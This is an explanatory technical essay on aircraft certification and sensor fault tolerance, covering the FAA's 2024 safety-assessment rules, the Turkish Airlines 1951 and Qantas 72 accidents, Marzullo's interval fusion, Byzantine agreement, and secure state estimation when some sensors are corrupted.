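In 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 115 calls for safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times, and for manufacturers to give the FAA the data and assumptions behind them. The FAA's 2024 circular implements this section and emphasizes clear documentation of failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

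Several parts of the circular would have applied directly to the argument for MCAS. Under the circular, manufacturers should justify their assumptions, and if they cannot validate a critical one, they should add a safety margin or show that the conclusion does not depend on it. They should check that a warning's sensors and logic detect the problem, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. Crew action should not replace proper system design. However, the circular is not binding, and specialists still have to judge what a crew can handle.

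Concern about these assumptions predates the 737 MAX. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the circular, cites a 2014 NTSB recommendation that the FAA ensure manufacturers fully justify the assumptions in their safety assessments for new technology. An advisory group recommended the rule's main elements in 2010, and Europe adopted similar requirements in 2020. The FAA rule took effect in September 2024 and put the ban on catastrophic single failures, for which the FAA had previously relied on guidance, into the text of rule 25.1309.

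The main addition concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. Suppose the monitor that compares two vanes can fail silently, and that a false vane reading would then be catastrophic. The manufacturer must show three things:

- Adding further fault tolerance is impractical.
- Once the monitor has failed, the remaining risk of catastrophe is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- The probability that the monitor has already failed is no more than 1 in 1,000.

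The overall limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour still applies. If the monitor fails once in a million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the probability that it has failed reaches 1 in 1,000 by the next check. If the vane fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the combined failure rate is then 10⁻⁸ per hour, which exceeds the limit. Checking the monitor every 100 hours lowers the combined rate to 10⁻⁹.

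These limits cover only catastrophic conditions, so they would not have applied to MCAS under Boeing's classification. New rules also reach modified aircraft slowly. Manufacturers can often keep older rules for parts that a change does not affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some of the design rules for the 737 MAX dated from the original 737's certification in 1967.

### Standards for machine learning

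Neural networks fit this system badly. Engineers can trace a line of code to a requirement, but a network's weights come from training data, and no requirement specifies each one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between the trial and error of machine learning and the fixed, documented stages of DO-178C. It cites projects that made the two compatible up to level C, for uses such as classifying runway signs, but says the standard methods are insufficient at higher levels.

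EASA has published a concept paper on how it expects to certify machine-learning systems. It extends the usual V-shaped process, in which engineers design down one side and test up the other, into a W with added stages for training and checking the model. Applicants have to bound how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data, and show that it behaves stably throughout its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work.

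The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues, who call it AS6983, described it as still forthcoming.

Part of the sensor assumption is built into the training data of a network that finds runways in camera images. If every training image comes from a clean lens, good test results are weak evidence that the network will work with a dirty one. The software team can no longer leave the sensor entirely to others, because the camera's defects affect what the network learns.

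Collision-avoidance networks are easier to certify because a lookup table already defines the correct output. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. Their best networks matched at least 97 percent of the table entries, and stored entries covered the rest. They compared the networks with the table at every grid point, so the combined system reproduces the original table exactly. Like the decision diagrams, it still depends on correct position estimates.

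### Whether the division works

Dividing software from sensors makes certification manageable. A software team can work from written requirements without modelling the airflow around a vane, and a supplier can test the vane without analyzing every program that uses it. The division also lets safety engineers ignore much of a system's internal complexity. In an FAA example, a system that predicts windshear may have complicated software, but its failures fall into three categories: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction.

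Defenders of this division can also point to aviation's safety record. In 2019 Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, credited certification with a major role in keeping fatal airliner crashes to about one in every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect these figures, so the division's own contribution is unclear from them.

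In the same letter, Hart warned that complying with every rule may not ensure safety when complex systems interact in unforeseen ways. Members of the review recommended evaluating how every design change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and mechanics.

Whole-aircraft analysis also has limits. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of highly integrated systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all their possible states. A more modest remedy would keep the division between software and sensors but make a named team responsible for each assumption that one side makes about the other. For a vane, that team would keep a list of every function that uses its reading and reassess the effects of a false reading whenever the list changed.

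## Two earlier accidents in which automation trusted one bad source

About ten years before the 737 MAX crashes, two airliners acted on false data from one source while other sources on board were correct. In 2008, an Airbus A330 dived over the Indian Ocean because one of its three air data units sent false angles of attack. Its computers compared data from all three units, but their algorithm could not handle one particular pattern of errors. In 2009, a Boeing 737-800 at Amsterdam cut its engine power in mid-air because one of its two radio altimeters indicated that it was on the ground. The autothrottle did not compare the two altimeters' readings.

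### Turkish Airlines 1951

An autothrottle moves the thrust levers to hold the speed the pilots have selected. The engines should be at idle just before touchdown, so the 737's autothrottle has a landing mode, "retard flare", that pulls the levers back. The main conditions for this mode are a radio height below 27 feet and flaps extended beyond 12.5 degrees, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

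The aircraft had two independent radio altimeters. The left one supplied the captain's display and the autothrottle, and the right one supplied the first officer's display and the right autopilot. Like MCAS with its single vane, the autothrottle used one source at a time. It switched to the right altimeter only if the left one labelled its own reading as faulty. The preference for the left side carried over from the original 737, which gave priority to the captain's instruments.

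On 25 February 2009 the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and labelled it "normal". The altimeter reads between −2 and −6 feet when the aircraft is on the ground, so −8 was physically impossible, but it was within the altimeter's design range. A check that rejected readings below −6 feet would have caught it. But the recorder also shows brief readings of −6 and −7 feet during the approach, and that check would have accepted the −6.

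The flight had come from Istanbul with 135 people on board. The first officer, still in training on the airline's routes, was flying with the right-hand autopilot. A third pilot sat behind as an observer. The false height reading set off the landing gear warning several times, and the captain remarked on the radio altimeter.

Air traffic control had directed the aircraft onto its final approach at 2,000 feet, slightly above the normal glide path. The crew therefore had to descend steeply while slowing down. Pilots normally do this with the engines at idle, so for more than a minute the fault produced what the crew expected to see.

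| Time | Event | Height | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | Aircraft picks up the runway's guidance signal | 2,000 ft | 175 kt |
| By 10:24:23 | Descent begins, retard flare starts and thrust goes to idle | 2,000 ft | 168 kt |
| 10:24:46 | Aircraft reaches the glide path | 1,300 ft | 169 kt |
| 10:25:10 | Crew selects landing flaps | 900 ft | 158 kt |
| 10:25:23 | Speed drops below the selected value | 750 ft | 144 kt |
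| 10:25:47 | Stick shaker warns of a stall | 460 ft | 107 kt |
| 10:25:56 | Crew selects full thrust | 350 ft | – |
| 10:26:02 | Flight recorder stops at impact | 0 ft | – |

The right autopilot had the correct height and kept following the glide path, raising the nose to maintain lift as the speed fell. Another part of the automation was already landing the aircraft, and their combined actions caused a stall.

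When the stick shaker started, the first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain then took control, the first officer probably let go, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, but the levers stayed at idle for several more seconds. Boeing's flight tests showed that recovering from a full stall takes 500 to 800 feet of altitude, and the aircraft had 400 to 450. It crashed in a field 1.5 km short of the runway. The three pilots, another crew member and five passengers died, and 120 people were injured.

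The Board criticized the crew on several points. Turkish Airlines required pilots to abandon an approach that was not stable at 1,000 feet. At that height the speed was too high, the thrust too low, the landing flaps not yet selected and the checklist unfinished, but the crew continued. All three pilots were then occupied with the checklist and related tasks, so nobody was watching the airspeed, even when its display turned amber and flashed. Lacagnina (2010), summarizing the findings for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes the pilots' reactions to the stall warning as uncoordinated and incorrect. Simulator tests showed that applying full thrust immediately would have saved the aircraft. The captain had last trained for this recovery about 13 years earlier, because the rules required no refresher.

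The Dutch Safety Board also found that the crew could not have known what the false height would do, because no manual available to them explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. Most of the odd indications pointed to the altimeter. Only the word "RETARD" on the pilots' displays directly showed that the autothrottle was in the wrong mode.

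### Years of false heights

Turkish Airlines had been reporting altimeter problems to Boeing since 2001, and other airlines had them too. Mechanics swapped antennas and computers and fitted gaskets to keep out moisture, but the false height readings continued. The Board found no single cause.

Recorded data from the accident aircraft contained 148 false heights in 1,143 flights over ten months. Assuming three hours per flight, the Board calculated a rate of one every 23 flight hours. Pilots reported only a small share. On each of the two days before the crash, the aircraft had gone into retard flare too early. Both crews disconnected the automation and landed safely. Neither crew recorded the problem, because it did not recur on the return flight or could not be reproduced on the ground.

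In June 2004, Boeing's Safety Review Board considered two similar cases, in which retard flare had started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet after altimeter readings of −7 and −8. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem. It reasoned that such an event was very unlikely below 500 feet and that pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. Boeing was relying on pilots as the backup in its safety argument, as it later did for MCAS.

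Earlier that year, Boeing had told airlines not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was out of order before departure. The advice did not cover altimeters that failed in flight. Boeing later explained that a cockpit checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and this altimeter gave no fault warning. That is a reasonable argument against adding a checklist, but the Dutch Safety Board thought Boeing should at least have told pilots about the link to the autothrottle.

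The recorded failure rates looked acceptable partly because they were based on reports. From 1999 to 2008, Boeing received only 46 reports of false heights affecting automatic flight across the whole fleet of newer 737s. Not all of the 148 false heights on the accident aircraft affected automatic flight, but the contrast suggests that reports were a poor measure of the problem.

The Board also questioned averaging the risk over all flight hours, because a false height can trigger retard flare only during the approach. If the vulnerable part of a three-hour flight lasts five minutes, the rate per hour of exposure is 36 times the rate per flight hour.

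### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. It had three air data inertial reference units, which turn sensor signals into values such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that the first unit began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received both stall and overspeed warnings. Two minutes later the aircraft abruptly pitched down.

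The flight control computers had commanded the dive to prevent a stall that was not happening. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in all. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

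Many of the spikes arose when the unit's processor attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The angle-of-attack vane was not the problem. The investigators never learned what triggered the mislabelling. They considered a software bug, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

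### How two spikes passed the filter

Each flight control computer received an angle of attack from all three units and checked them 25 times a second. In simplified form, the algorithm worked as follows:

1. Compare each value with the median of the three. If one differs by more than a threshold for over a second, reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. In normal operation, use the average of the first and second values, and limit how fast the result can change.
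3. If the first or second value strays too far from the median, hold the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take the average of the current first and second values. For this one sample, skip both the comparison with the median and the limit on the rate of change. Then return to step 2.

Airbus chose not to rely on the median alone because of where the three vanes were. The first was on the left side of the fuselage, and the other two were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand vanes could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too.

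The algorithm handled most faults well. If a value jumped and stayed wrong, the computers rejected the unit after one second and averaged the other two from then on. A single short spike had no effect because it ended before the 1.2-second hold did. Further spikes during the hold also had no effect if they ended before it did.

The weak point was step 4. If the first spike lasted less than a second, the computers did not reject the unit. If another spike was present when the hold ended, they accepted it as valid. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with these values:

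| Time from start of first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Before 1 s | Spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| Until about 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| Afterwards | Spike ends | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The rate limit was meant to soften sudden errors, but now it slowed the return to the correct value. The angle stayed above the triggering threshold for about 1.8 seconds. The function that prevents stalls moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and the one that counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed moved them by 6. Meanwhile, the captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The third unit was working normally, so taking the median at 1.2 seconds would have given about 2.3 degrees, and the aircraft would not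 have dived.

Duplicating the computers did not help much either. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and the channels disagreed about the spike because they sampled the data at slightly different times. That disagreement stopped the first computer from controlling the elevators, but only after the dive had begun. A different computer controlled the elevators during the second dive, and it used the same algorithm.

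### Why reviews and tests missed it

Airbus had added the 1.2-second hold to fix a problem with the original algorithm, which came from the smaller A320. In December 1991, during a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control design, both right-hand values were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to protect against two wrong values. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could safely fly on an old value while maneuvering, so the computers had to take a new one at that point, which meant they could accept a single wrong value.

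The safety assessment listed the right danger, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. But it identified only one cause, two units being wrong at the same time, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus's engineers had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. In their experience a flight had very few spikes, if any, and the unit manufacturer's failure analysis did not mention repeated ones.

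A rough example shows how much that assumption matters. If a seven-hour flight has two half-second spikes at random times, the chance that the later one is present 1.2 seconds after the earlier one began is about 1 in 25,000. With 100 spikes there are 4,950 pairs, so the expected number of dangerous pairs is about 0.2. A test program with one or two random spikes per simulated flight would almost certainly miss the flaw. Airbus told investigators that testing every combination of inputs was impractical.

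The fault was also very rare in service. The ATSB knew of three cases of the repeated spikes in 128 million hours of unit operation, two of them involving the same unit. In 28 million flight hours of the A330 and A340, only the Qantas flight had dived because of them. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ events per hour, which meets the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" failure. A single event is weak evidence of the true rate, but it suggests that the design missed Airbus's own stricter target of 10⁻⁹.

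### What a correctness proof would have caught

The programs in both accidents did what their designers had specified. Airbus wrote the A330's functional requirements in a formal language and generated much of the code from them. The dive commands matched the system's design. In tests after the Amsterdam crash, the same type of autothrottle responded as designed to a false height labelled "normal". As with MCAS, a proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented either accident.

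Such a proof could have found a different bug, in the autothrottle that another supplier, Rockwell Collins, made for later 737s. Regulators had certified its software, but the Dutch tests showed that it could enter retard flare using heights labelled "non computed data", which it was designed to ignore.

Finding the A330's flaw would have required checking a stronger property, such as "If two units are correct, the third cannot move the angle used by more than 2 degrees, whatever it sends." The hold lasts 30 samples, so a program that could choose the first unit's value at each step could violate this property with a sequence only slightly longer than that. Automated tools could probably have found such a sequence, at least in a model of the algorithm alone.

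But the engineers would have had to leave the faulty unit's behavior unrestricted. If they had assumed that a fault is either one short spike or a lasting error, the proof would have succeeded, but it would not have covered the Qantas flight. In the four-variable model, assumptions about the timing of errors belong in IN, as do assumptions about their size.

For the 737, setting the left altimeter to −8 feet and leaving the right one correct would have been enough to show the problem, with no special timing. Boeing already had real examples from 2003, so its engineers would have learned little from a proof tool. Their mistake was to misjudge how reliably pilots would respond.

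The consequences also depended on the height at which each function could act. Near the ground, the A330's stall protection waited two seconds before responding, and the computers rejected a unit that stayed wrong for one second. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse than the injuries on the Qantas flight. Retard flare is meant for landing, so a false activation happens when the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

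### Changes to both aircraft

Airbus gave crews a procedure for handling the spikes and then redesigned the algorithm. CAPA's *ATSB releases second report into Qantas A330-303 in-flight upset* (2009) shows that the software changes were under way by November 2009. The ATSB considers a repeat of the same type of accident ruled out. Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled other air data and found some minor weaknesses against repeated spikes, which arose only when one unit was already unavailable. The manufacturer of the units had not identified the cause of the fault, so it set out to improve the built-in test that detects the fault.

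A partial remedy for the 737 had existed since 2006. New aircraft came with software that allowed retard flare only if the two radio heights differed by no more than 20 feet. A disagreement between two altimeters doesn't show which one is wrong, but it is reason enough not to cut the power. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had an autothrottle that could not run this software, and no regulator had made it mandatory. In the Dutch tests, the software also did not always prevent a false activation.

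After the crash, Boeing began studying whether the older autothrottles could make a similar comparison. The Board recommended that regulators require a correction to the autothrottle's response to false heights, and that they and Boeing consider an audible low-speed warning. Turkish Airlines added stall recovery to its regular pilot training. In a March 2009 bulletin, Boeing advised crews to monitor their speed and the autothrottle mode carefully, but pilots were still the main protection against a false height.

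## Combining several sensors with a proven error bound

The A330's algorithm for combining three angle-of-attack readings handled the faults its designers expected but failed on a pattern they hadn't considered. Some other fusion algorithms are proven to return a result that contains the true value, whatever the wrong sensors send and whenever they send it, as long as no more than a stated number of sensors are wrong at once.

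### Marzullo's algorithm

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) replaces each reading with an interval that should contain the true value. A vane that reads 5 degrees and is accurate to within 1 degree gives [4, 6]. The interval must also allow for the reading's age. If the angle can change by at most 3 degrees per second and the reading is 0.2 seconds old, the interval grows by 0.6 degrees on each side, to [3.4, 6.6].

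Suppose there are n sensors and at most f of them are wrong. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect the n intervals for the same quantity at the same moment.
2. Find the smallest value that lies in at least n − f of them, and call it l.
3. Find the largest value that lies in at least n − f of them, and call it h.
4. Return the fused interval [l, h].

A program can find l and h quickly by sorting all the endpoints and moving through them from left to right. It adds one to a count when an interval begins and subtracts one when an interval ends. The count first reaches n − f at l, and the same sweep from the right finds h.

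The result contains the true value V because at least n − f sensors are correct and each correct interval contains V, so V lies in at least n − f intervals. Since l is the smallest value with that property and h is the largest, V is between them. The proof holds no matter what the wrong sensors report. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, checked it with PVS, a program for machine-checked proofs. Computers that set their clocks over the internet use a modified version of the algorithm to choose among time servers.

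### Three sets of readings

In these examples the true angle of attack is between 5 and 6 degrees, and the engineers have assumed that at most one vane is wrong (f = 1).

| Intervals | Values must lie in at least | Fused interval | Contains the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 6], [5, 7], [24, 26] | 2 intervals | [5, 6] | Yes |
| [5, 7], [24, 26] | 1 interval | [5, 26] | Yes |
| [5, 7], [24, 26], [24, 26] | 2 intervals | [24, 26] | No |

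With two good vanes out of three, the fused interval is narrower than any single reading. We can also identify the faulty vane, because a correct vane's interval would have to overlap [5, 6].

With only two vanes, whose intervals don't overlap, the readings show that one vane is wrong but not which. The fused interval contains the true value but is 21 degrees wide. It includes the values between 7 and 24 degrees, which are outside both vanes' intervals, because Marzullo's method fills the gap to give the controller a single interval.

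In the last row, two vanes are wrong at once, so the assumption that at most one is faulty (f = 1) is false. The resulting interval is narrow but about 20 degrees too high, and the overlap test rejects the only correct vane. Setting f = 2 would have given [5, 26], which contains the true value but is too wide to be of much use.

A controller written for exact values also needs new rules for intervals. The rule "push the nose down if the angle exceeds 12 degrees" is ambiguous for the interval [5, 26]. If every value must exceed 12, the stabilizer doesn't move, but if one value is enough, it does. Marzullo argues that someone has to choose between these readings by considering the hazard. For example, a pressure relief valve should open if any value in the interval is above the limit, because an unnecessary opening is better than an explosion. For a function like MCAS, "every value" is the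 safer reading when one vane is falsely high, and it then has much the same effect as the two-vane comparison that Boeing later added to the 737 MAX.

### How wide the fused interval can be

A fused interval that contains the truth may still be too wide to act on, so Marzullo also proves limits on its width. Suppose fewer than half the sensors are wrong. At least n − f intervals contain the fused interval's lower end, l, and at least n − f contain its upper end, h. There are only n intervals, so at least n − 2f of them contain both ends and are at least as wide as the fused interval. The fused interval is therefore no wider than the (2f + 1)th narrowest reading. With three sensors and f = 1, that is the widest reading.

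This limit is weak if the widest reading comes from a faulty sensor. Suppose the true value is 6, two correct sensors give [4, 6] and [6, 8], and a faulty one gives [−90, 90]. The fused interval is [4, 8], twice as wide as either correct reading. However, each end of the fused interval lies in a correct interval, and every correct interval contains the true value, so the fused interval is never wider than the sum of the widths of the two widest correct intervals.

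If fewer than a third of the sensors are wrong, n − 2f is greater than f, so at least one of the intervals containing both ends of the fused interval is correct, and the fused interval is no wider than that reading. Adding a fourth sensor at [5, 7] to the previous example gives a fused interval of [5, 7]. If half or more of the sensors are wrong, the fused interval can be wider than every reading, as it was with two vanes.

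For the one-third case, Rushby's summary gives a tighter limit on width, that of the (f + 1)th narrowest correct interval, but a small example contradicts it. With f = 1, correct readings of [−1, 0], [0, 1] and [−5, 5] and a faulty reading of [−100, 100] combine to give [−1, 1], which is twice as wide as the second-narrowest correct reading. Rushby's machine-checked proof covers containment but not width.

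Another weakness is that a small change in one reading can make the result jump. Take four sensors with f = 1:

| | Fourth sensor at [10.1, 12] | Fourth sensor at [10, 11.9] |
|---|---|---|
| Other three sensors | [4, 6], [5, 12], [5, 10] | The same |
| Marzullo's interval | [5, 6] | [5, 10] |
| Schmid and Schossmaier's interval | [5, 10] | [5, 10] |

A shift of 0.1 degrees moves the upper end of Marzullo's interval by 4 degrees. If a controller used the midpoint, its angle estimate would jump from 5.5 to 7.5 degrees, and Rushby warns that such a "thump" could reach the actuators. Ulrich Schmid and Klaus Schossmaier avoid this by using the (f + 1)th largest lower end and the (f + 1)th smallest upper end as the ends of their interval. Small changes in the readings change this interval only slightly. It is sometimes wider than Marzullo's but always contains it, so it also contains the true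 angle.

### Agreement among computers

So far, one computer has received all the readings. Aircraft usually have several computers, and a faulty unit can send different values to each of them. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out how many computers are needed to tolerate such faults. All working computers must end up with the same list of values, one per computer, and the list must include the actual value held by each working computer.

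Three computers cannot guarantee that the working ones agree if one is faulty. Suppose A, B and C each have a vane, and C sends A a reading of 5 degrees but sends B a reading of 25. When A and B exchange the values they received, B reports to A that C sent 25. A can't determine whether C sent conflicting values or B is misreporting what C sent. A has to record 5 in case B is the faulty one. By the same reasoning, B has to record 25, so the two working computers disagree.

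A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. Each computer sends its value to the others and then passes on what it received. If C sends 5 to A and 25 to B and D, then A, B and D each hold three reports about C (5, 25 and 25) and all record 25. If no two reports match, all three record a default value. Pease and colleagues prove that tolerating f faulty computers takes at least 3f + 1 computers, and their method uses f + 1 rounds of messages.

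The faults are called "Byzantine" after a later version of the problem, in which generals must agree on a plan although some are traitors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) also explains why connecting every computer to the same wire doesn't help. A faulty device can put a marginal voltage on the wire, which one computer reads as 0 and another as 1.

Signed messages reduce the number of computers required to 2f + 1, according to Lamport's note on the 1980 paper, because a faulty computer can no longer alter a report without detection. He adds that many engineers rule this method out because secure digital signatures are expensive, although simple ones are enough to protect against random faults. A former Boeing employee wrote to him in 1997 that the company's airliner designers had known about Byzantine faults since 1986, but that its military and space station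 engineers had not understood them in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Computers can agree on a false reading. In the example, A, B and D agree that C's vane reads 25 degrees when the real angle may be 5. If C works perfectly but its vane is miscalibrated by 21 degrees, as on Lion Air 610, all the computers receive the same false reading. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution only ensures that all the computers use the same ones. They also recommend redundant sensors. The computers can first agree on the list of intervals and then each run Marzullo's algorithm on it, but the limits on faulty computers and faulty sensors are separate assumptions.

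The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm produces only approximate agreement between computers. Each computer collects intervals from all the sensors, discards every region that lies in fewer than n − f of them, and averages the midpoints of the remaining regions, weighting each midpoint by the number of intervals that contain its region. For readings of [3, 6], [4, 7], [5, 8] and [5, 9] with f = 1, the region from 5 to 6 lies in four intervals and the region from 6 to 7 in three. The estimate is (4 × 5.5 + 3 × 6.5) / 7, or about 5.9. If a faulty sensor sends different intervals to different computers, their estimates differ, but only by a limited amount.

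*Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) compares such methods in a simulation with ten sensors, one to seven of them faulty. Marzullo's algorithm and Brooks–Iyengar both did well while no more than a third of the sensors were faulty, in line with their worst-case guarantees. A generalized Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, designed to minimize the average squared error, was the most accurate. Among simple weighted averages, the one tuned most strongly for agreement between computers was the least accurate, which shows that the two goals can conflict.

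### Using a model of the motion

Marzullo's algorithm compares sensors that measure the same quantity at the same moment. A model of how the machine moves allows comparisons between different quantities measured at different times. For instance, two readings from a distance sensor also give the speed.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study linear systems of the form

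x(t + 1) = A x(t), y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

where x is the state, y is the list of sensor readings, and e is the list of errors. The matrix A describes the motion and C describes what each sensor measures. An attacker controls up to s sensors, the same ones throughout, and may add errors of any size to them. The other entries of e are zero, so the basic theory leaves out ordinary noise. Known commands to the actuators don't change the results.

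A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives the main result in the form used by Yasser Shoukry and Paulo Tabuada: the state can always be recovered despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

The number 2s comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings. Suppose that states x and x′ both fit the data, and that each explanation assumes at most s sensors are wrong. Together, the two explanations treat at most 2s sensors as wrong, and the remaining sensors are correct under both. If the remaining sensors still determine the state, x and x′ must be equal.

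Suppose instead that removing some set of 2s sensors makes x and x′ indistinguishable. Split those sensors into two groups of s. If the state is x, an attacker who controls the first group can make it report what it would report under x′. If the state is x′, an attacker who controls the second group can make it report what it would report under x. The readings are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell x from x′.

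For example, the state of a car moving at constant speed consists of its position and speed. Three position sensors can tolerate one corrupted sensor, since any one of them gives both quantities over time. Two position sensors and a speedometer cannot, because removing both position sensors leaves only the speed. If one position sensor is off by a constant 15 m, the two position readings differ by 15 m, and the speedometer is consistent with both. As with the two vanes, the system can detect the fault but cannot identify the faulty sensor.

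The model does help if the faulty sensor drifts. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and one position sensor's error grows by 2 m every second. Its readings imply a speed of 22 m/s, while the other position sensor and the speedometer both indicate 20 m/s, so the first sensor must be the faulty one. Without the model, the speedometer could not be used to check the position readings.

*Sparsity in control problems* describes the general case, in which constant sensor errors can imitate a different state if A has an eigenvalue of 1, meaning that some part of the state can persist unchanged. A car that starts 15 m further along stays 15 m further along, so a constant 15 m error looks like a real position. Recovering the state then requires assuming that only a few sensors have such errors.

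Under the 2s condition, fewer than half the sensors may be corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every choice of A and C reaches this maximum, such as two out of five sensors or one out of four. Their result assumes the matrices can contain arbitrary numbers, but real machines often have sensors that measure only one part of the state, like the speedometer, so engineers have to check the condition for the actual design.

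The check takes a lot of computation. With 20 sensors and s = 3, it must test observability for each of the 38,760 ways to remove six sensors. Recovering the state can be just as hard, because the ideal method looks for the smallest set of sensors whose corruption would explain the readings. Fawzi and colleagues therefore minimize the total size of the errors, which a computer can do efficiently, instead of the number of corrupted sensors. This gives the right state only under a stricter condition. For every nonzero state, the combined response of any s sensors must be smaller than the combined response of all the others.

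### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended the 2s condition to more complicated systems and examined what remains possible when it fails. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) finds the same pattern in nonlinear systems. Detecting an attack on s sensors requires the system to stay observable after any s sensors are removed, and determining the true state requires it to stay observable after any 2s are removed. When only the first condition holds, several states may be plausible, and a conservative controller needs an action that is safe in all of them.

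*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) addresses attacks that break the 2s condition in linear systems. A fast earlier method split the state into parts and determined each part by majority vote among the sensors that could observe it. It doesn't work against these attacks because it requires an even stricter condition than 2s.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports two methods that can recover the state even when half or more of the sensors are corrupted. These methods need further conditions, because the one-half limit applies to any method that must work against every possible attack. For example, if two correct vanes read 5 degrees and two wrong ones read 12 and 25, the matching pair gives the right answer. But if both wrong vanes read 25, there are two matching pairs and no way to choose between them.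 An attacker who can coordinate the errors would aim for the second case, and a shared physical cause could produce it by accident.

Speed also remains a problem. According to *Sparsity in control problems*, neither Shoukry and Tabuada's recursive estimator nor a 2024 alternative performs satisfactorily using only the current measurement. The survey covers newer algorithms for that setting, which assume the attacker's errors stay constant.

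### When the model is wrong

All these methods treat A as known. If the machine moves differently from the model, correct sensors can look faulty. Suppose a car has three position sensors and a model that expects a constant 20 m/s, but a jammed brake slows the car at 5 m/s². The third sensor has failed and extrapolates from the old speed, so its readings match the model while those of the two working sensors don't.

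| Time | Distance expected by the model | Two working sensors | Failed sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 17.5 m | 20 m |
| 2 s | 40 m | 30 m | 40 m |

No constant speed fits the working sensors' readings, so treating only the failed sensor as faulty doesn't explain the data. The smallest set of sensors whose failure would explain the data is the two working ones. The ideal method of Fawzi and colleagues would discard both and accept the position from the failed sensor. A program that also enforced s = 1 would detect that two faulty sensors exceed the limit and could raise an alarm instead of giving an answer, but it couldn't determine whether the sensors or the model were at fault.

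Marzullo treats a model as one more sensor. In his example, a program controls a train using track circuits, which detect whether the train is on a given stretch of track. The program also calculates the train's position from its starting point and the commands sent to it. This "model sensor" is very accurate at first and can expose faulty track circuits. Marzullo writes that if it is wrong, either the control program is faulty or the description of the environment is incorrect. Because the model counts as one of the n sensors, the others can outvote it. In the car example, Marzullo's algorithm with f = 1 would still fail, because two of the four sources, the model and the failed sensor, are wrong and agree with each other.

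### Satellite navigation

Aviation receivers for satellite navigation already use a related method, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver has four unknowns (its three coordinates and its clock error), so it needs signals from at least four satellites. With a fifth, it can check whether any position fits all five signals to within normal noise. If none does, at least one signal is wrong. With six, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn to see which omission makes the remaining five consistent.

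These numbers match the observability conditions for s = 1. Detecting a fault requires four satellites to remain after removing one, and identifying it requires four to remain after removing two. The satellites must also be well spread across the sky, since signals from nearly the same direction add little information.

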